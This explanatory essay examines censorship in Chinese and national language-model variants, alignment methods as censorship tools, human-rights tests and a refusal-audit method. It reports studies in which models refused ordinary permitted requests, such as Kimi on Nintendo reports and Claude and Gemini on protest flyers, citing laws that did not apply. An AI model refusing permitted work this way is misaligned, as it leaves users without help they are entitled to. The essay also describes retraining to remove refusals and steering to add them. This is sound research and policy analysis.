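The provider's filters affect only customers who connect to its service, but they can interrupt ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on financial questions. Only 18 of 23,736 attempts ended in a lasting refusal, most often because a company report mentioned a Chinese political leader. Requests to Kimi K2.6 through its developer's own service led to 20 refusals, six of them on questions about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive. A bank might accept a failure rate this low, but it would have trouble predicting which reports would cause failures.

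CEIAS could not tell which restrictions were trained into the four models it studied and which were added later, because it accessed the models through OpenRouter. This service sends questions to various hosting companies, some of which may add prompts or use altered versions of the models.

Someone with the model's parameters can also change its trained behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that retrained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to suppressed questions. Their versions refused fewer political questions and kept most of the model's reasoning ability. But a company will retrain a model this way only if it knows about the problem and wants to spend money on it, and many will care only about whether the model writes good code.

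Evidence is mixed on whether distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, transfers censorship. *R1dacted* also tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and Ko cites it as evidence that censorship can transfer this way. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a case where it did not. An open DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The outcome probably depends on which answers the developers use, because a model distilled only on mathematics and programming is trained on few of the original's political answers.

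Singapore's SEA-LION, a national variant now based on Alibaba's Qwen, starts from Qwen's trained behaviour but doesn't get the filters on Alibaba's website. Further training on Southeast Asian text could weaken that behaviour or leave it largely intact. A Chinese model can also influence a national model that isn't built on it. Qwen may have influenced Switzerland's Apertus, for example, when it scored answers for that model.

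## Whether tools for pluralism make state-mandated values easier to build

Chinese companies built their content controls mostly from keyword lists, filters and ordinary training. Researchers of pluralism have developed subtler methods, which can make a model answer as a Nigerian, a Confucian or a mild traditionalist might. A government could use the same methods to make a model answer as the government would like. The argument that this is a serious danger has three steps:

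1. The methods work for any value target, whoever wrote it.
2. They make a target cheaper to impose, or let an operator impose it more precisely.
3. Governments can compel companies to use the methods, or pay them to.

If all three claims are true, better tools for pluralism also help censors. The evidence is strongest for governments' power to compel or pay, which China and others already use. It is weakest for the claim about cost and precision, because censors already have cheap tools that work and pluralism research may not improve them much.

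### Alignment methods as a censor's toolkit

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes the fullest case for the danger. The paper, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is about alignment methods in general. Ball and Hackemann argue that the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can equally stop it from recounting a massacre. They also worry about manipulation, in which a model distorts facts or gives biased answers, often without the user knowing.

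All alignment changes what a model writes, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to identify misuse. They count a use as misuse if it meets either of two criteria:

- It violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can neither see the decisions nor challenge them.

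A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre meets the first criterion even if the law requires the refusal. The second covers companies as well as governments, and it is quite broad, since nearly every commercial developer makes some hidden choices that benefit itself. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about cases such as hate speech, and that researchers' backgrounds will affect their judgments.

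They then compare how easily someone could misuse alignment at each stage.

| | Filtering pretraining data | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining process | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
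| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit projects such as Amália, whose preference training needed far less computing than its pretraining. The methods that require the fewest resources also change the model least. A ministry can change a system prompt in a minute, for example, but the model keeps the knowledge and habits it had before.

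Ball and Hackemann give real cases for each stage. In pretraining, Chinese companies reportedly remove problematic material, and the *People's Daily* has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. In post-training, China's regulator reportedly wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The national standard now in force sets much lower minimums. At run time, Elon Musk's company apparently changed Grok's system prompt to bring its answers closer to his views. One instruction in the prompt was to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to praise Hitler.

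These cases show that governments and owners already control models at every stage. But censors used keyword lists long before chatbots existed, and none of the cases involves a method developed for pluralism. Ball and Hackemann mention pluralistic alignment approvingly, as work that helps under-represented groups.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss the objection that alignment research should stop, because adults are entitled to the information they ask for. On this view, tricks that get around a model's restrictions are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users, and that failures will matter more as AI acts with less supervision.

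Others would call the risk exaggerated, since governments can ban a model, and democracies have laws and courts that prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann answer that legal protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce it. In the United States, the First Amendment might even protect a private owner who slants a model. Ball and Hackemann don't answer the point about bans, which is the more serious objection.

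### Whether the methods work for any target

The claim that alignment methods work for any target is close to true by construction. In the preference training that the Amália team used, for example, the training program tries to increase this quantity for each pair of answers:

log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

The formula does not depend on who preferred the answer or why. If a ministry swapped the two labels, the same program would train the model in the opposite direction.

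*Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced a way of training models from written principles, acknowledges that its methods "have a dual use" and make it easier to "train pernicious systems". It adds that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have hardly observed. Needing less feedback could also help a censor, because fewer people would be in a position to object to the training or leak its details.

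Pluralism researchers give similar warnings. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) admits that "steerability cuts both ways" and leaves it to governance to decide which trade-offs a service should let people adjust. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) mentions "malevolent actors", and *Modular Pluralism* gives the example of hateful fringe communities that want better representation. None of these warnings names governments. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) found that steering can add political refusals to a model as well as remove them.

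However, some models resist some targets. In the human-rights study by Samway and colleagues, Claude largely resisted the pro-government prompt in English. A developer could deliberately train for such resistance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many alignment techniques probably raise the risk of misuse, because people can only misuse a system on purpose if they can control it. Their argument concerns future AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work, but it also applies to chatbots. They add that alignment need not raise this risk in principle, for instance if a system has the goal of resisting misuse.

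Developers can't lock a pluralistic model to a single outlook, because that would stop Vietnamese schools as well as Vietnamese censors from adapting it. They still have to decide which outlooks to allow.

### What governments can compel or buy

Chinese law already requires companies to build specified values into their models. According to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu, specialized government teams audited models, focusing strongly on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention, or of government attempts to build politically aligned models, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. Governments can also pay for what they want, as the American rules on buying AI and the Emirati chatbot project show. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a government could coerce a model's designers directly.

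Governments already pay for some pluralism research. Two US military research agencies, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, helped fund *Modular Pluralism*, and Kim and colleagues did part of their work on VALUEFLOW within South Korea's national AI project. Such funding is ordinary and doesn't suggest a plan to censor anyone, but officials in both countries presumably know that the methods exist.

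A state can force a company to obey if the company is based in the country or wants to sell there, but it has little control over an open-weight model running on a laptop abroad. Power over companies also doesn't determine which methods they use. China's regulator mostly specifies results, and a company will normally choose the cheapest method that achieves them. Pluralism research would therefore make state-mandated values easier to build only if it offered something cheaper or more precise than what companies already have.

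### What pluralism research adds

The most concrete addition is data on what different groups value. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned the results of an international values survey into about 500,000 training examples for 20 countries. They sampled 100 respondents per country, matched to the population by sex, age and education, and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote several dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot, each with one answer that fitted the respondent's views and one that took a contrasting position.

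The researchers then used preference training to make separate versions of a small Llama model for five countries. On a different survey, the training reduced the gap between the model's answers and the country's profile by 16 percent for Japan and 28 percent for India, with the other three in between. Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by only 1 to 6 percent. In a comparison for India, examples based on survey answers reduced the gap by 18 percent, compared with 7 percent for examples based on generic personas, so the survey data seem to help.

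The same process would work on made-up survey answers. A ministry could fill in the questionnaire with official positions, invent 100 loyal respondents and generate thousands of examples from them. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately keep their own values out of the data. If a respondent thinks that men have more right to a job than women, the examples defend that view. This is reasonable for researchers who want to represent people faithfully, but it also means that the method would accept whatever a ministry enters.

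The results are still crude. The five trained models kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' real profiles, so they resembled each other much more than the countries do. Their answers on gender equality hardly changed on average, perhaps because Llama's existing safety training discourages unequal treatment. A government could probably use this method to shift a model toward its values, but it could not count on matching a detailed set of values.

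VALUEFLOW also gives an operator finer control, by letting them request a value at a chosen strength. A censor might use this to let criticism through while still blocking attempts to organize people. Chinese models refuse even plain criticism, and Liu and colleagues point out that this deprives the government of information about grievances and failed policies. But most of the models could already distinguish criticism from organizing, so the refusals probably come from companies' fear of punishment, which better steering would not remove.

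Pluralism researchers have also produced ways to measure how well a model follows a given set of values. *Steerable Pluralism* comes with public data sets for this purpose, and a ministry could replace the answer key with its own positions. China's tests mainly check for banned content and wrong refusals. With such a score, a regulator could also measure how well each company's model argues the government's case.

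Finally, pluralism research supplies a respectable vocabulary, so a government can present an imposed value target as cultural alignment or respect for diversity. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) satirizes this by applying pluralistic alignment to a system that turns people into nutrient slurry, promising to "democratize" it and produce a diverse range of victims. The vocabulary may matter more to companies than to governments, because officials were appealing to national values long before pluralism research began, while a company that would be embarrassed to sell censorship can now call it localization.

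### What censors can already do

A government that wants to control what people learn from chatbots has little need for tools for pluralism. It can ban foreign models, as China did when it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. It can require keyword filters, which are cheap and understandable to officials. It can have companies fine-tune their models on approved answers. China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, six months before Sorensen and colleagues published the roadmap that gave pluralism research much of its vocabulary.

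Ordinary training can also slant a model's answers without using pluralism research. Waight and colleagues slanted a small Llama model's answers by training it with a standard technique on text the Chinese state had already produced.

Pluralism methods are also poorly suited to what censors usually want. They change how likely different answers are, while a company that faces punishment for a single forbidden answer needs to prevent it entirely. Run-time methods are especially unreliable. The instructions that made Grok praise Hitler were presumably not meant to do so. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites research in which naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models' answers closer to local values for 71 to 81 percent of countries but did not remove the models' Western lean. Value instructions also lose force over a long conversation. The Chinese services that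 Ablove and colleagues tested still rely on filters as well.

China's controls also seem to work without changing a model's general moral outlook. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires with those of thousands of people in both countries. One questionnaire asked about moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, and the other asked whether 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. Every model that gave enough answers was closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the second questionnaire, this lean was only about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only a little.

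This is good evidence that a state can censor political subjects without controlling a model's values. It could also mean that the Chinese government has not yet achieved everything its law demands, and that data like PLURAL's would help it do so. The findings don't show which reading is right, partly because the official socialist values may differ from what ordinary Chinese people think about divorce. The moral questionnaire also doesn't distinguish well between the two countries. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

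### Why slanted answers are harder to notice

Those who worry about pluralism tools can reply that bans and filters are weaker because people notice them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls refusals hard censorship and the omission of key facts soft censorship. A user who gets a refusal knows something is missing and may look elsewhere. Pan and Xu point out that a chatbot usually gives some reply, which makes suppression less obvious than a deleted post. They expect the greatest harm to people who know little about a subject and ask in order to learn.

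Users also resent refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports experiments in which users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. A company that wants to satisfy both a censor and its customers therefore has a reason to give an incomplete or slanted answer instead of refusing.

Slanted answers can change minds too. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), American Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a chatbot, not knowing that it might be liberal, conservative or neutral. The biased versions influenced participants' opinions and decisions, whether or not participants shared the bias. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a study in which a writing assistant suggested biased text to people answering questions on issues such as the death penalty. Participants'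 views moved towards the suggested position, even if they used none of the suggestions. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made no difference. The study's two experiments had 2,582 participants, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

The reply is partly persuasive. A government that could slant answers reliably would have an advantage that a ban can't provide, because people would keep using and trusting the chatbot. But neither experiment compared slanted answers with refusals, or with the propaganda that people in a censored country already see. The Llama experiment also shows that a censor doesn't need pluralism research to slant a model. The research might help a censor keep a slant small enough to escape notice and check that it works, but that help is probably modest while the methods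 remain this imprecise.

### How pluralism can hinder censorship

The same research could also make censorship harder. A model with Overton pluralism would present an official position alongside its rivals. But this protection depends on who decides which views are reasonable. If a government removes one of four views, the remaining three may still look balanced, and users may be less suspicious than they would be of a one-sided answer. Overton pluralism therefore helps most where the government doesn't control which views are included.

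Letting users choose their own perspective would seem to weaken a state's control more directly, as long as the state can't override their choice. A student could ask for the official account of a protest and then for the protesters' account. However, *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as letting "users or deployers" choose. A ministry that runs the service can fix the perspective in the system prompt and tell the model to ignore requests for another. User choice also poses a risk in free countries. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, discusses models that adapt to each user's ideology and become personalized echo chambers.

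Competing models are probably the best protection of the three, because no single operator controls them all. Ball and Hackemann also recommend competition, among other remedies. Users can compare the models' answers, and a slant is easier to see beside a neutral alternative. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot answers with neutral ones across 11 scenarios and recognized the manipulation 83 percent of the time. The rate was 91 percent when the chatbot favoured a brand but 50 percent when it flattered the user excessively. People who saw only the manipulative answer would presumably have done worse. Most users don't ask two chatbots the same question, but the few who do may be enough to expose a pattern.

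National variants can add to this competition. A Portuguese or German model gives people everywhere another source, and open-weight models are hard for any government to withdraw. But a state can also use its national model to replace foreign ones. The Chinese government promotes domestic models and blocks ChatGPT, so most people in China choose among services that all follow the same rules. Whether a national model weakens or strengthens censorship therefore depends a good deal on whether people may still use foreign ones.

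### When one country's rules reach everyone

Without local adaptation, a company must choose which rules its single global model follows. Ball and Hackemann expect some companies to avoid the cost of separate versions by applying the most restrictive country's rules to all users. The strictest governments would then decide what users in other countries may read.

Suppose a company serves 50 countries and each bans 20 topics that no other country bans. A single model that obeyed every ban would withhold 1,000 topics from everyone. With a separate compliance layer for each country, each user would lose 20. Real bans overlap, and a company would ignore the rules of countries whose markets it doesn't need, so the gap would be smaller. A single model can obey many bans at once, but it can't obey contradictory requirements about what to say. If Russia required a chatbot to deny that the Soviet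 Union occupied Estonia, and Estonia required it to affirm the occupation, no single answer could satisfy both. The company would have to adapt the model, avoid the subject or leave one market.

The evidence that the strictest rule spreads is mixed. Ball and Hackemann's main example is Google's past agreement to censor search results to operate in China, but Google censored only a separate Chinese site. OpenAI likewise plans to restrict answers only where local law requires it. But Chinese chatbots apply Chinese restrictions to users in Taiwan, and X changed one of Grok's image features worldwide after several governments objected. Companies seem most likely to apply a rule everywhere when it comes from their home government or when hardly anyone objects to it.

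Cheap methods of local adaptation make it less likely that one country's censorship will spread to others. A company that can change a model's rules for one country by editing a written policy has little reason to impose Vietnam's restrictions on Brazil. But the same methods may leave people in Vietnam worse off, because companies have one less reason to refuse a censorship law when complying costs almost nothing. If complying required an expensive separate model, some companies might refuse or leave, and the government would have to choose between weakening its demand and losing the service.

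## Telling local adaptation from censorship

The same training methods can teach a model polite Thai or stop it from discussing the king, so knowing the method doesn't show whether a change is local adaptation or censorship. How the change affects users and who decided on it are more helpful evidence.

### Five questions

A parent, a journalist or a school that is thinking of buying a national variant could ask these questions about any local change to it:

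1. Does the change affect the language and tone of an answer, or its facts? A model can explain a vaccine in Basque, or more formally, and the user still learns the same things. If it leaves out the side effects, she does not.
2. Do users know about the change? A notice in the answer itself is worth more than a policy document that few people will read.
3. Can users reach another version? In practice this means without breaking the law, paying much more or identifying themselves to the police.
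4. Who set the value target, and by what process? A consultation counts for little if no objection could have changed the result.
5. If the change restricts what people can say or learn, does the restriction pass the test that human-rights law applies to limits on speech?

The answers don't add up to a score. A notice makes an unjustified ban less harmful but doesn't justify it. Popular support doesn't justify it either, since a majority could vote to stop a minority from describing its own history.

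### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes all four parts of a test:

- Legality: a published law states the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it covers.
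- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
- Necessity: the government can show that the speech really threatens that aim.
- Proportionality: no milder measure would work, and the restriction does not cost more freedom than the threat justifies.

The treaty's text does not mention proportionality, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, treats it as part of necessity.

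China's ban on content that harms the nation's image would probably fail the first two parts, because the phrase is vague and a nation's image is not on the list of aims. Other laws look reasonable as written but fail when applied. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes a law in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí against AI-generated impersonation and disinformation. The law exempts journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video that accused the governor of corruption.

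The treaty binds only the states that have joined it. China signed it but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, applies those principles to AI developers in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It argues that a developer should look for ways to respect human rights even when a government demands the opposite.

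### Three cases

Suppose a government gives the company that runs a chatbot three rules: address users formally, do not deny the Holocaust, and do not criticize the monarch.

| Question | Formal address | Ban on Holocaust denial | Ban on criticizing the monarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone or facts? | Tone | Few facts, but some persuasive and fictional writing | Facts and opinions about a public figure |
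| Do users know? | Yes, from every answer | Yes, if the chatbot cites the law when it declines | Often not, if it changes the subject |
| Can they reach another version? | Yes, usually by asking | Usually, through a foreign service | Only if the state leaves foreign services open |
| Who decides? | Usually a language team or a ministry | A parliament, with courts that can narrow the law | Often people whom critics can't safely challenge |
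| Does it pass the human-rights test? | It restricts nothing, so the test doesn't apply | Disputed, though a narrow ban has a good case | No |

Formal address is the easy case, but rules about how to refer to other people can become political. Thai has a special vocabulary for royalty, and a chatbot that uses it when writing about the king is following ordinary usage. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the king with a student who doesn't use that vocabulary, the rule restricts content. People also disagree about which title to use for someone who has changed gender, so a ministry that chooses one for every user is taking a side.

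Democracies disagree about Holocaust denial, which Germany and France punish and the US Constitution protects. The UN Human Rights Committee has not been entirely consistent either. In 1996 it upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews, partly because such statements could strengthen antisemitism. In 2011, in its general guidance on Article 19, it rejected laws that punish opinions about historical facts. Supporters of the bans reply that denial is an attack on living Jews as well as a claim about the past.

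This disagreement matters less for a chatbot than one might expect. An accurate model won't deny the Holocaust in any country, so the ban mostly affects users who want a persuasive denial or lines for a fictional denier. How the company interprets the law matters more. A chatbot can decline to write a denial pamphlet and still explain what deniers claim and how historians know they are wrong. A filter that blocked every question about denial would also block a pupil's questions for her history homework, which even people who support the law should call disproportionate.

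A ban on criticizing a monarch removes information about someone with public power. In Thailand, each insult to the king can bring 3 to 15 years in prison. Defenders of such laws say that the monarchy holds the country together and that attacks on it threaten public order. Protecting public order is a legitimate aim, but the government would have to show that ordinary criticism causes disorder and that a narrower law, such as one against threats, could not prevent it. The Oversight Board cites the UN committee's guidance that laws penalizing criticism of authority are incompatible with the treaty. Some European monarchies still have such laws. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Spain for convicting two men who had burned a photograph of the king and queen.

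A company might refuse for the user's own protection, since she could go to prison for sharing what the chatbot wrote. A warning would give her much of the same protection and let her decide.

### An audit with invented numbers

To answer the first question, an outsider has to know what the model does. Suppose an auditor can use both a national variant and the base model it came from. She writes 200 politically sensitive questions and 200 ordinary ones matched for length, difficulty and format, much as Pan and Xu compared sensitive questions with milder ones. She might pair a question about why a protest ended in deaths with one about why a ferry accident did. She then puts all 400 questions to both models and counts the refusals.

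| | Sensitive questions refused | Ordinary questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National variant | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Base model | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

excess = (40 − 5) − (4 − 3) = 34 points

Subtracting refusals on ordinary questions corrects for a variant that refuses more questions of every kind, as an over-cautious model might. Subtracting the same difference for the base model then corrects for reluctance that the variant inherited.

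The margin of error depends on the four refusal rates, written as fractions *p*, and on the number of questions in each group, *n*:

margin = 1.96 × √(sum of p(1 − p) for the four rates ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.355 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.083

The excess is therefore 34 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 42. Chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The calculation assumes that the 200 questions in each group are independent. If the auditor wrote 20 versions of each of ten questions, and the models treated every version of a question alike, she would in effect have only ten questions per group. The margin would then be roughly 37 points, larger than the excess. The formula also treats the two models' answers as unrelated, so it somewhat overstates the margin if both tend to refuse the same questions.

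An excess of 34 points means that something done after the base model was finished made the variant avoid sensitive subjects. This does not prove censorship, because a variant that only refused to write denial pamphlets could also produce an excess. The auditor has to read the refused questions and apply the human-rights test to them. She should also repeat the audit on the public service, since the operator can add steering that does not appear in the model's published parameters.

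### What refusal counts miss

A variant could answer all 400 questions and still mislead by leaving out facts or slanting them. To catch omissions, the auditor can list the key facts for each question beforehand, using several independent sources. For the protest, these might be the date, the number of deaths, who fired the shots, who gave the order and what the government says happened. Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer then tick off the facts it contains. If the base model averages four of the five facts about protests and the variant two, but they include equally many facts about accidents, the variant is probably suppressing facts about protests.

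Slant is harder to grade, because an answer can contain all five facts and still favour one side. Graders can compare mirrored requests, such as the best arguments for and against a new law, or assessments of a domestic and a foreign president with similar records. The auditor should recruit graders with different politics and publish how often they disagreed. Graders will probably disagree more about slant than about refusals. Two of the Oversight Board's reviewers independently judged whether each of 390 answers was a refusal, and they almost always agreed. The Board also counted disguised refusals, such as a protest flyer that praised the person it was supposed to criticize.

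Poor knowledge of a language can look like censorship. A model trained on little Khmer may give a short, vague answer about Cambodia's king because its Khmer is weak, and it may answer a question about plumbing the same way. To separate the two causes, an auditor can put short Khmer news articles in the prompt and ask for summaries, using one article about a sensitive event and one about an ordinary event. Both tasks require about the same command of Khmer, and the articles supply the facts, so a much worse summary of the sensitive article would suggest suppression.

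A model can also contain more information about a subject than its competitors and give users less of it. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* cites a November 2025 experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, which found that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organizing in China than Gemini or ChatGPT but suppressed it more aggressively.

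### Why American models are not a neutral baseline

An auditor without access to the base model might compare the variant with a well-known American chatbot instead. This is risky, given the Oversight Board research that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The Board tested whether ten models would help people criticize governments around the world.

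In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated each request five times in English, with the hosting companies' optional filters turned off, from an internet address in Australia, where it is legal to criticize any of these governments.

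The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Leaving out the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek hardly changes the result. The other eight, all American, refused about 34 and 16 percent, going by the published rates. The table shows the eight models for which the Board's text gives both rates.

| Model | Refused, restrictive places (%) | Refused, permissive places (%) |
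|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 59 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 30 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. One refusal, for a flyer against Turkey's president, included the explanation that the model could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro refused four of five flyers against the Thai king and all five against the Cambodian king. Its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against insulting royalty, which did not apply to a user in Australia.

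The study doesn't establish why the models behaved this way. The Board suggests that some of the pattern comes from weak associations in the training data and some from later tuning, and Osmonbekov adds that nothing in the research shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The models may have learned to treat some places as sensitive. The size of the overall effect is also uncertain because the study covered only ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a plausible range of about 3 to 27, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets.

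In the same study, the models refused 41 percent of requests for opinions, whether the government was restrictive or permissive. When they answered, they were more likely to find no good reason to protest if the government was restrictive. Of 232 such answers about restrictive governments, 57 percent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. This could be sensible concern for a protester's safety, but a user who gets a one-word "no" may take it to mean that the government has done nothing wrong.

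These habits can distort an audit. Suppose a Thai company builds on a base model that, like Llama 4 Maverick, refuses 30 percent of requests to criticize restrictive governments and none of the requests to criticize other governments. The Thai variant refuses 35 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second.

excess = (35 − 5) − (30 − 0) = 0 points

The auditor would find no excess, even though the model refuses more than a third of requests to criticize the country's rulers. She should therefore publish the raw refusal rates next to the excess and use several comparison models from different countries.

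A model can comply with every request and still be biased. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, but its opinions were favourable to Taiwan's leaders and institutions about half the time and to those of Chile or the United States 2 to 3 percent of the time. Checking answers against documented facts doesn't require a neutral model, but it only works for questions with factual answers. All ten models are older than those their companies now offer, so an auditor would have to repeat the comparison with current versions.

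### Safeguards when the government is the censor

Ball and Hackemann propose more transparency and outside evaluation, competition between models, and greater awareness among users and researchers. They admit that the debate "has yet to provide answers" for cases where the state itself is the malicious actor. Most safeguards that others have proposed share this weakness, though some less than others.

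Published value targets let people argue about what a model should do. Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They suggest extending the EU's AI Act, which already requires some disclosure to the authorities. Under a censoring government, publication helps foreign researchers more than it helps citizens. China's published national standard doesn't contain the thousands of keywords that each company has to compile.

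Notices tell users about a restriction when it affects them. The Oversight Board recommends that a notice name the jurisdiction and the restriction, and that it cover informal government pressure as well as formal orders. This goes further than OpenAI's promise to disclose legally required omissions in its consumer products. Such notices are practical, since Meta already tells users when it removes a post at a government's request. But the operator should write the explanation itself rather than leave it to the model, because the tested models cited policies that they did not apply to other leaders. A government that censors can also forbid the notice. A foreign company could then still publish the government's demands abroad, which a domestic company would rarely dare to do.

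Independent audits are more robust, because outsiders can question a chatbot without anyone's cooperation. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests that cover politics worldwide and look for authoritarian leanings as well as left-right bias. If the government is the censor, auditors abroad can expose the censorship as long as they can reach the service. They can't force the government to stop, and local auditors may face arrest.

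This work also needs funding. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that cuts in US government funding have weakened Freedom House, whose ratings the Oversight Board used to choose its countries. Freedom House's 2026 report on internet freedom covers 38 countries, after it paused work on another 34, and Google is among the funders. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust that Meta does not control. These arrangements don't prove bias, but auditors of AI companies would be more convincing if they had other sources of income.

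Human-rights due diligence means a supplier investigates how a product could harm people's rights, tries to prevent the harm and checks whether it succeeded. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) ask this of companies that help governments build AI, and say localization should never take priority over human rights. They also say companies should challenge censorship orders in court and, if they can't resist an order completely, limit the restriction as much as possible in time, area and type of content. For a ban on criticizing a monarch, that would at least mean not restricting users in other countries.

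A supplier's due diligence can work against a censoring government only if the supplier is willing to lose the sale. Just Security gives the example of Pathumma, a Thai model from a government agency. The agency also announced funding from an Nvidia subsidiary for further work on a Thai model. The article, whose writers also co-wrote Freedom House's internet report, predicts that developers who give in to official pressure will build Thailand's speech restrictions into their systems, but it presents no tests of Pathumma. Nvidia could set conditions before it provides money or chips. The developer of an open-weight model has much less influence because it can't take the model back after release. Freedom House also wants governments to assess the human-rights impact of their own AI systems. This is useful in a country with a free press and independent courts, but a government that censors on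 purpose would be assessing its own censorship.

A choice of models can protect users even if every other safeguard fails. Ball and Hackemann compare this with journalism, where readers rely on a variety of newspapers because no single one is neutral. But a censoring government can block foreign chatbots, as China does, or restrict the internet itself. In 2026 Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days, according to Vesteinsson. Providers later sold access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who consented to surveillance. A scientist working on Iran's national AI platform has said it is designed to run even if the country is completely disconnected. Russia requires providers to keep approved services running during shutdowns and restricts the VPNs people use to reach anything else.

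In such countries, keeping a choice of models open therefore depends mostly on keeping people connected. Freedom House has long asked democracies to support tools for getting around censorship, and in 2026 it asked them to support satellite internet too. Satellite access is harder to block than a cable, but Iran jammed signals from the satellite provider Starlink, and at least one man died after a violent arrest on suspicion of having a Starlink terminal.
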